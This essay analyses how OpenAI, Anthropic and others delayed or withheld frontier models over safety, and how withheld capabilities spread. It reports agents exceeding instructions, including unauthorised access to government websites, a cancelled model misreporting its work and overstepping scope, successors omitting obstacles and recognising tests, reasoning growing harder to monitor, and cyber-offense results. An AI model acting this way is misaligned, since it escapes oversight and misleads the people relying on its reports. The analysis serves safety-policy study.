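On 1 September OpenAI explained why it had delayed GPT-6 Astra, its next major model. It said its safeguards had to stop malicious users from using Astra to attack well-protected systems, and had to detect and contain harmful actions that Astra took without permission. OpenAI applied the second requirement to its own development work as well as the public release.

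Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking, as Astra did, if it can do either of two things:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, with no human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of Chrome tasks Anthropic had used to test Fable 5. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser, and it escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

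OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its training systems, limit their network access, expand monitoring and tighten its alignment requirements. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. These runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, were for future versions of Astra. The main one restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments when it published its explanation.

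The framework commits OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had said earlier that Astra might reach the threshold, but it confirmed the rating only on 1 September, in the post where it also judged the safeguards good enough for release. The halt was therefore over, or had never formally begun, by the time the rating was official. It was sensible to start work on safeguards before the rating was final, but OpenAI controls when the commitment takes effect, because it decides when it has enough evidence to assign the rating.

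To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, kept its classifiers, and made the model stricter with accounts that looked risky. It first opened advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its trusted access scheme. To guard against unauthorised actions by the model, OpenAI trained it to respect restrictions and stay within its task, and added a monitor that checks its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. ChatGPT users may then get a chance to review the action, while in the API the task ends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes internal measures, including encrypted copies of the model and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

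| Test | Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed hacking requests refused | OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Runs with an attempt on an off-limits target | Simulation of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with cyber safeguards not intervening | 56% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour | Simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

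The refusal figures are for requests that someone had tried to disguise or push past the model, so they don't mean that Astra helps with one in twelve plain requests for an attack. They also count only the model's own refusals, and a classifier might stop some of the 8.5% that got through, as it might have stopped some of Sol's 41%. The result is strong as a comparison between the two models, but it is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who may need only one method that works.

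For the second test, OpenAI planted decoys around tasks that were very hard or impossible and recorded whether the model went after the decoys instead. OpenAI had told the models to develop exploits and had set its safeguards to monitor but not intervene, so the 56% is for Sol under unusual pressure, with no safeguards to stop it. OpenAI's Lithuanian launch page gives 48% for what seems to be the same comparison. Astra's zero is impressive, but how strong the evidence is depends on the number of runs, which OpenAI's 1 September post doesn't give. By the rule used earlier for red-teaming, no attempts in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

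OpenAI also modelled this test on one well-known incident, and had good reason to train against a repeat. The coding simulation is probably a better guide to ordinary work, since it drew on the kind of tasks OpenAI's staff set. Serious flags fell by about half in that simulation.

Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and OpenAI's monitor, one of the company's main defences against unauthorised actions, relies partly on reading it. On release day, OpenAI disclosed that this reasoning was less useful for monitoring than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. Most of the evidence came from adversarial tests, and OpenAI still judged Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. The company therefore released a model that seemed to behave better but was harder to check. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously and would need ways of auditing alignment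 that don't rely on written reasoning.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a pass mark before it released Astra on 3 September. It must have had some internal requirements, since it wrote of higher alignment thresholds and of a test that could block internal use, but it published its results without saying what results it needed. Nobody outside the company could tell whether refusing 85% of the jailbreak requests would also have been enough, or whether a single attempt on a decoy would have stopped the launch. OpenAI cited its framework's usual standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

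Outsiders would have had little time to apply a pass mark anyway. OpenAI released the model two days after announcing that it considered the safeguards sufficient. The full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, is dated the day of the release. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported that enterprise customers in the Daybreak scheme got the model first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. This staged release left too little time between stages to learn much.

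### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

Less than three weeks later, OpenAI paused training again after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume training its most advanced models "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This is almost identical to the uncheckable promise about phishing emails that the fictional company made earlier.

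On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also more often exceeded what OpenAI calls its "scope authorization" by continuing without asking for permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

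The second fault is closely related to the persistence that made the model attractive. An agent has to persist through obstacles to be useful, but one that never gives up may go around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. Jain said the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The first fault makes the second more dangerous, because users can't correct what an agent did if they get a false account of it.

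Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would concentrate on making later, more capable models safer. Zeff's description has proved more accurate, since the next Astra model to go on sale was GPT-6.2, on 17 November. OpenAI abandoned a particular model but still intended to sell a more independent agent, which it in effect withheld for about seven weeks.

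Scientists who commented for Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but disliked how OpenAI had reached it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that a company would stop a release over safety tests, but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought that governments needed to set enforceable limits, and that slowing down wasn't the point. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

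The car comparison is only partly fair, because a regulator can measure how often brakes fail and set a limit. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI had not said what the bar was, and Baronchelli himself noted that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. The cancellation might reflect a demanding standard, or the model might have been so unreliable that any company would have dropped it. Jain's explanation suggests one possible standard, that a new model should behave no worse than the one it replaces.

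GPT-6.2 Astra did not clearly meet that standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. The first fault Jain had given as a reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 was of the same kind. It may well have been milder or rarer in GPT-6.2, and a company can reasonably accept a small step back in one area. But OpenAI gave no comparable figures when it cancelled GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell how much the two models differed in honesty.

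Matching the last model's scores may not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the problems get harder and the tests more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in real use. The formula above supports the claim that the problems get harder, because if the rate of unauthorised actions stays the same while people give agents twice as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles.

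OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to jailbreak in some respects, so it made them refuse more high-risk requests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that stricter cyber safeguards might hinder some security research. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for reporting the regression plainly.

An outside test led OpenAI to strengthen one of GPT-6.2's safeguards before release. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, got access on 26 October and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. It had asked a version of the model without the separate classifiers for help evading biosecurity screening, and this version rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested the same way. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied an updated version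 that refused all the requests. Versions with the full set of public safeguards had refused them throughout, so the released model would probably have done so even without the update, but with one layer of protection instead of the two OpenAI had intended.

SecureBio had about two and a half weeks with the model before delivering its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale four days later. This is a good example of what a waiting period can achieve when someone outside the company has access. SecureBio's work concerned biology, though, not the honesty and permission problems that had led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed such problems doesn't necessarily remove their cause, and that a developer needs evidence that the improvement holds in other situations.

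### Anthropic's three delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive called for new laws on advanced AI and described what the company had already done voluntarily (Amodei 2026). He still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but thought the industry had to slow down enough to proceed safely.

News reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a delay of at least six weeks to training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a six-week delay to a public release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with a pause in releases.

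Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until January, a delay of six weeks or more (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first big stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Releases had also stopped, but that was a separate decision, and Amodei did not give its length in weeks. He also described a third delay, in letting Anthropic's own staff use a finished model.

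| What Anthropic delayed | Why | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Until it can improve the classifiers |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | It was still testing the model and strengthening its monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Pretraining of its next model | To protect the weights better and improve alignment | January at the earliest |

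Only the first is conditional non-release in the usual sense, because Anthropic had built the models, delayed some launches and named the safeguard it was waiting for. Amodei said the company had found that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". OpenAI had compared GPT-6.1 with the previous model, whereas Anthropic's standard apparently rises with capability. Anthropic's principle is better, because a classifier that an expert can beat in a week may be tolerable on a model that saves an attacker a few hours but intolerable on one that can run the whole attack.

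Amodei did not say how good the classifiers would have to be or who would decide when they were good enough. Outsiders know even less about this pause than they did about Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic published a long account of the model it was withholding.

Amodei said Anthropic could extend the pretraining delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This sets a review date, which most of the earlier cases lacked, and the default seems cautious, since unsatisfactory progress means more waiting. But Anthropic is again judging its progress by a private standard. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident or credible sign of one. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time.

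Delaying pretraining is safer than delaying a release because nobody can steal, misuse or lose control of a model that doesn't exist yet. But almost nobody outside the company can tell whether the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee would probably expose it.

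That is some protection, but outside evaluators could provide better. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. They could probably confirm when the run began and what had changed by then, if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; it would be half of a three-month lead. He made the announcement eleven days after Anthropic's record stock market listing, when he might have been expected to reassure investors about growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was more skeptical of the company's record of costly choices. In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, sometimes doesn't, and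 sometimes has little choice because of circumstances, in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### Models that stay inside the company

Six days before the essay, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

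The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't show what share of the staff agrees with them. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Still, the report is consistent with what the companies said publicly. OpenAI had cancelled a model two months earlier because it exceeded its instructions, and within a week Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had stopped general releases of new frontier models.

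Both companies discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders might then benefit through narrower products for science, mathematics or business. This would address misuse fairly well because criminals couldn't access the models to jailbreak them, although they might still try to steal them.

Delaying release would do much less about models that exceed their instructions. Mills' sources said the newest models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in the companies' own tests, and confining the models to those companies would not by itself fix that. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which doesn't address internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed it directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and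 covered its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

Anthropic is right about this, but restricting a model to internal use does reduce the risk. A developer can run the model on fewer tasks, in isolated systems, with staff who know what to look for. It can also shut the model down without disrupting customers' businesses. The reduction in risk depends heavily on the developer taking these steps, as the Hugging Face incident shows. OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its training systems after the incident had already affected people at another company.

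Withholding a capability also leaves the developer as its only user. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A company can also use such a model to build its successor. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for AI self-improvement, meaning that the model could significantly speed up AI research. This danger arises largely inside AI companies, where the research happens, so withholding the model from customers would leave much of the danger in place. If an internal model helps to produce a stronger one before the safeguards for the first are finished, safeguards will fall further behind capabilities.

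Developers have therefore begun to set conditions for their own use of a model. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February and, by November, was limiting its own use of a newer model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as a further experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anyone with access to the company's records can easily check that it waited, but the rule guarantees only a two-week delay, and Anthropic still decides what it must learn about the model in that time.

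## Whether withholding delays the spread of a capability

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it expected attackers to get something similar before long. Less than six months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for the company in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived". Some of that delay, and perhaps most of it, would have happened without withholding, because a rival needs months to build its own model whether or not Anthropic sells one.

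### A date nobody can observe

The delay that withholding causes is the difference between two dates:

delay = *T*<sub>withheld</sub> − *T*<sub>released</sub>

Here *T*<sub>withheld</sub> is the date a comparable capability became available without safeguards, and *T*<sub>released</sub> is the date that would have happened if the holder had released its model. Anyone can look up *T*<sub>withheld</sub>, at least roughly, but *T*<sub>released</sub> is unobservable because the holder didn't release the model.

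People usually quote the gap between the announcement and the first open equivalent instead. How well the gap measures the delay depends on what the holder would otherwise have done. Suppose a company announces a model on 1 January and keeps it private, and another developer publishes the weights of an equally good model on 1 July. The gap is six months in every row of this table, but the delay ranges from six months to zero.

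| What the company would otherwise have done on 1 January | Capability available without safeguards | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Published the weights | 1 January | Six months |
| Sold guarded access, which attackers learn to jailbreak reliably by March | 1 March | Four months |
| Sold guarded access, from which a rival distils an open model by May | 1 May | Two months |
| Sold guarded access, and the safeguards hold | 1 July | None |

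If the alternative to withholding was open weights, the gap is a fair measure of the delay. The main uncertainty is which later model counts as equivalent, so the delay is bounded by the release of the first open model that comes close and the release of the first that is clearly as good. If the alternative was guarded access, the gap is only an upper limit on the delay and can be far too high. Most companies that withheld models would have kept the weights on their own servers anyway, so the lower rows are usually more realistic.

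Withholding a capability could even speed its spread. A company that refuses to sell something people want leaves those customers to whoever sells it next, and the unmet demand may attract funding for an open version that would otherwise have come later. This is hard to prove in any particular case.

### Which routes withholding blocks

Withholding works best against distillation, because an imitator needs the model's outputs and can't get them if nobody outside the company can use the model. Guarded access only partly prevents this. In June 2026 researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The suggestion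 may be wrong, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were both on general sale, and one would expect distillation to happen with such models.

How much time a company gains by blocking distillation depends on how well distillation works. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 claimed that distilled models don't match the original's full performance, though they appear to on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, and gave GLM-5.1's hacking skills as an example. If Lebovic is right, selling a model helps imitators more than the White House thought, so withholding it delays them more.

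Withholding a model gives only limited protection against theft. The weights are on the developer's servers whether or not it sells access, so it has to protect them either way. Fewer machines may hold a copy if the model has few users. But a company that announces it has built a model too dangerous to sell also alerts thieves that the model is worth stealing.

Withholding a model does not stop people from replicating it using a published method. The students who copied GPT-2 and the engineers who built a system like Microsoft's VASA-1 both worked from papers the original developers had published. A company that wants to prevent this has to withhold the paper as well.

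A company can't stop others from discovering the same thing independently, but it can avoid helping them. Merely announcing a model can help them, even if the company publishes no details. Suppose a laboratory could try to build a similar model for $10 million and would earn $30 million if it succeeded. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in three. If the laboratory's engineers put the chance at 20%, it won't try. If a rival then announces that it has built such a model, the engineers might raise their estimate to 60%, and the laboratory would go ahead.

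Withholding a capability can't stop a rival from releasing it, and may encourage the rival to do so, because the first company to sell the capability gets the customers that a more cautious company turned away.

A company that cared only about slowing others down would therefore say nothing about the capability. But then defenders wouldn't know what to prepare for, and nobody could hold the company to an unpublished release condition. Every developer in this history that set a public condition slowed others down less than it could have by staying silent.

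### How GPT-3 spread

The most careful study of these routes is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), which presents case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. OpenAI described GPT-3, a text generator with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, and sold access to it through an API while keeping the weights private. Cottier traced how each developer obtained its model, distinguishing open publication, deliberate replication, and incremental research, in which a developer builds its own improved model instead of a copy. He also estimated what the models cost and judged what had helped or hindered their developers.

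According to the summary of Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 came out. No one completed a deliberate replication of GPT-3 or published an equally good model until May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, when Meta did both with OPT-175B.

Neither figure exactly matches the gap defined above. DeepMind did not publish anything about Gopher until December 2021, a year after it had the model, and never released the weights. So a second company had the capability after seven months, but this gave the public no new access to it. Meta gave the full-size OPT weights only to researchers who applied for them, which is less restrictive than an API but still a restriction. For people without research credentials, the gap was a little longer than 23 months.

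Copying was much cheaper than inventing:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Cottier's estimate of GPT-3's total cost is rough, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million. Even at the bottom of that range, Meta spent less than half as much as OpenAI.

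Cottier found that access to computing power was a significant barrier to building these models, while open-source tools and the publicity around GPT-3 sped their development. He also thought it likely that OpenAI and DeepMind had slowed the spread significantly by waiting to publish the GPT-3 and Gopher papers. These findings suggest that holding back news of a result delays rivals more than announcing it and holding back the weights. This is one researcher's reading of nine cases, and he could not test what would have happened without the publicity, but it fits the expected-value argument above.

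The study is also a poor guide to how long a lead lasts now, because in 2020 few organisations had the chips or staff to train a model of this size.

### Image generation in 2022

Two years later, open developers needed only months to catch up with image generators that OpenAI and Google were withholding.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 April 2022 | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 and lets a few hundred people use it |
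| 23 May 2022 | Google announces Imagen, with no code and no public demo |
| 22 June 2022 | Google announces Parti on similar terms |
| 20 July 2022 | OpenAI starts inviting a million people from its waiting list |
| 22 August 2022 | Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion |
| 28 September 2022 | OpenAI drops the waiting list |
| 28 April 2023 | Stability AI's DeepFloyd group publishes IF, based on Imagen's design |
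| 12 October 2023 | Google adds image generation to an experimental version of Search |
| 1 February 2024 | Google adds it to Bard, its chatbot |

All of these systems turn a written description into a picture. Google had trained Imagen partly on lightly filtered images and captions from the web. The company warned that such data contains pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and that Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes. It decided not to release Imagen to the public "without further safeguards in place", and used the same words about Parti. It also said that the safeguards it intended to work on for Parti included filtering prompts, filtering outputs and recalibrating the model.

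Google's condition does about as well on the five-part test as Anthropic's condition for Mythos Preview. Google named the capability and the kind of safeguard, but gave no pass mark, decision-maker, review date or rule for responding to rivals. A rule for responding to rivals would have applied within three months.

OpenAI instead released DALL-E 2 in stages. It removed violent and sexual images from the training data, blocked prompts that broke its rules, and at first did not let users upload realistic faces. In May it reported that its systems or users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images people downloaded or shared, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those flags. It then let in more people. This is how a staged release is supposed to work, although the early users were hand-picked and knew OpenAI was monitoring them.

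Stable Diffusion came mainly from independent research. In December 2021, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen DALL-E 2, researchers at LMU Munich and the start-up Runway had described a way to generate images with less computing power. Their system works on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end. Stability AI paid for the computing power to train a large version, at a cost that its founder, Emad Mostaque, put at about $600,000. The trained model could run on a good home computer.

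OpenAI and Google had helped Stable Diffusion's developers even while withholding their own image generators. Stable Diffusion reads the user's prompt with CLIP, a model whose weights OpenAI had published. The developers noted that they kept CLIP fixed during training, as Google had done with the part of Imagen that reads the prompt. Google had described that choice in a paper it published when it announced that it was withholding Imagen.

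The early leak of Stable Diffusion's weights made little difference because Stability AI already planned to publish them soon. The software came with a filter for sexual images, which users could disable by changing a line or two of code, and a licence that banned various harmful uses. People soon used it to make pornography, including of real people, which OpenAI's rules and filters were meant to prevent.

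Stable Diffusion came out about four and a half months after DALL-E 2 was announced, three after Imagen and two after Parti. It was worse than Google's models at complicated prompts and could rarely spell a word correctly in a picture. IF could spell, and it scored slightly better than Imagen on the standard test of image quality that Google had used. Its developers followed Imagen's published design closely and used a text model that Google had released for anyone to download. If Google would otherwise have published Imagen's weights in May 2022, then withholding them delayed an open equivalent by between three months, if Stable Diffusion counts as equivalent, and eleven, if only IF does.

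But Google would probably have offered a guarded service, as it eventually did, and this would have had little effect on when Stability AI finished its model. If so, withholding caused almost no delay. It is harder to judge whether withholding sped up the release of Stable Diffusion. Mostaque presented the model as an alternative to leaving the technology with a few companies, and the waiting list for DALL-E 2 made that argument more attractive. However, the research was well under way by then, so the closed models brought the release forward by a little at most.

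OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks after Stable Diffusion appeared. The company credited the safeguards it had improved during the staged release. Competition probably affected the timing too, since a waiting list makes less sense when people can download a free alternative.

Google took much longer to release Imagen. In November 2022 it announced a small demo in which people could use Imagen only to design a city or dress up a monster. In October 2023, almost 17 months after announcing Imagen, it put a version into Search for adults in the United States who had signed up for experiments. This version did not generate photorealistic faces or named public figures, and it added an invisible watermark, SynthID, which Google had developed in the meantime. Imagen 2 became generally available to business customers in December 2023.

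These were real safeguards, and the watermark went beyond what Google had mentioned in 2022. The bias that had worried Google proved harder to fix. Three weeks after adding image generation to Bard, which it had since renamed Gemini, Google stopped it from generating images of people because it had produced pictures such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for prompts where that was plainly wrong. Google began restoring the ability six months later.

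### Did small models already have Mythos's skills?

Measuring a gap for Mythos Preview first requires deciding whether it could do anything new. Finding a flaw in software and building a working attack on it are separate skills, and the evidence supports different answers for each.

The sceptics' best-known evidence is about finding software flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving small, cheap open-weight models the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The models recovered much of the same analysis. Taken alone, this result would imply no gap between Mythos Preview and models that anyone could already download.

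However, the models had a lot of help. According to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the testers told them which parts of the code to look at and what kind of flaw to look for, and gave them hints. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. The same commenter pointed out that the models flagged all 18 flawed samples but also 12 of the 18 sound ones.

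That error rate would severely limit the model's usefulness. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections of code and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model that flags every flawed section and two-thirds of the sound ones produces 6,670 warnings, of which 10 are correct. A reviewer would have to check about 670 warnings to find each flaw.

Fort's company, AISLE, which sells AI security tools, then ran a fairer test. *System Over Model* describes a simple program that scans a whole codebase without being told where to look. Using models with as few as 3.6 billion active parameters, the program repeatedly found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos Preview's main discoveries. It also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Fort argues that "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" will find more flaws than one brilliant detective.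 AISLE has a commercial interest in concluding that a good system matters more than a good model, but it published the program so others can check. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* noted that neither AISLE's report nor a similar one settled whether Mythos was still better at building usable attacks.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined the results of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

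Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage, so people were searching much harder. In curl, a widely used data-transfer tool already scanned with several AI systems, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. For most of its partners, the model's advantage may have been that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

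In April, therefore, Anthropic mainly withheld the ability to build attacks. Attackers could already get much of the ability to find flaws from other models by writing some software around them.

### When rivals caught up with Mythos Preview

Among closed models, whether withholding delays the spread of a capability depends on the test. In April, some people thought GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview within weeks. Epoch AI traced this partly to a mix-up between two versions of the Anthropic model. GPT-5.5 was close to an early version that some testers had used, but well behind the one Anthropic gave its partners. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by 23 June, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber had overtaken even the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

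The consulting firm Booz Allen got a different result when it tested 18 American and Chinese models under the same conditions. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), a Chinese report on the results from early September, gives Mythos a score of 80. The next highest scores were 49 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 46 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Mythos completed a whole attack without human help, but Booz Allen expected most of the others to catch up within six months. It also found that a Claude Sonnet model, which scored 13 alone, performed about as well as Mythos once connected to an "attack harness", software that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. An attacker with a good harness may therefore have had less to gain from Mythos than the benchmarks imply.

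OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was clearly comparable to Mythos Preview. The first comparable closed model therefore came between eleven weeks and five months after Mythos Preview. But those models had safeguards, were limited to vetted users, or both, so their release dates don't show when the capability became available without safeguards.

Whether withholding delays the spread of a capability depends mostly on open-weight models. These had not caught up in hacking ability when Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, although some observers thought they had. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued ten days later that they had closed the gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, before the jump in April. The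 UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same on short tasks, but on simulated attacks on whole networks it found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). It also warned that this estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

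The next open-weight model from Z.ai came much closer. On 14 August the company announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This was itself a small case of conditional non-release, unusual in having a release date from the start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. The weights came out a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

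The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own figures on whether its model was an equivalent. Z.ai compared it with Mythos 5, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview.

| Z.ai's test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 also fell further behind when it had more time. For comparison, Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, which was better than GLM-5.2, scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's measurements. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but behind the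 leading closed models.

Anthropic was more impressed with GLM-5.3. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reported that the company's tests put the two models close together at building attacks. Anthropic had reasons to stress the resemblance, because it had predicted that other developers would soon match Mythos Preview and it benefits from pointing out a competitor's weak safeguards. But it also had a reason to play the resemblance down, since few companies like to announce that a free product is nearly as good as one they restrict.

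The practical evidence supports Anthropic more than it supports the sceptics of GLM-5.3. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) described using GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The fix shows the attacker where the flaw is, so this tests the ability to build attacks, the skill that had set Mythos Preview apart.

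Epoch AI estimated the lag again in October, when Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored about where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Counting the same lag from 7 April suggests that an open model would equal Mythos Preview between early October and early November, one to two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out. This fits the other evidence that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview but not quite equal. I would put the gap at five months for an open model good enough to worry defenders and seven months for a full equivalent.

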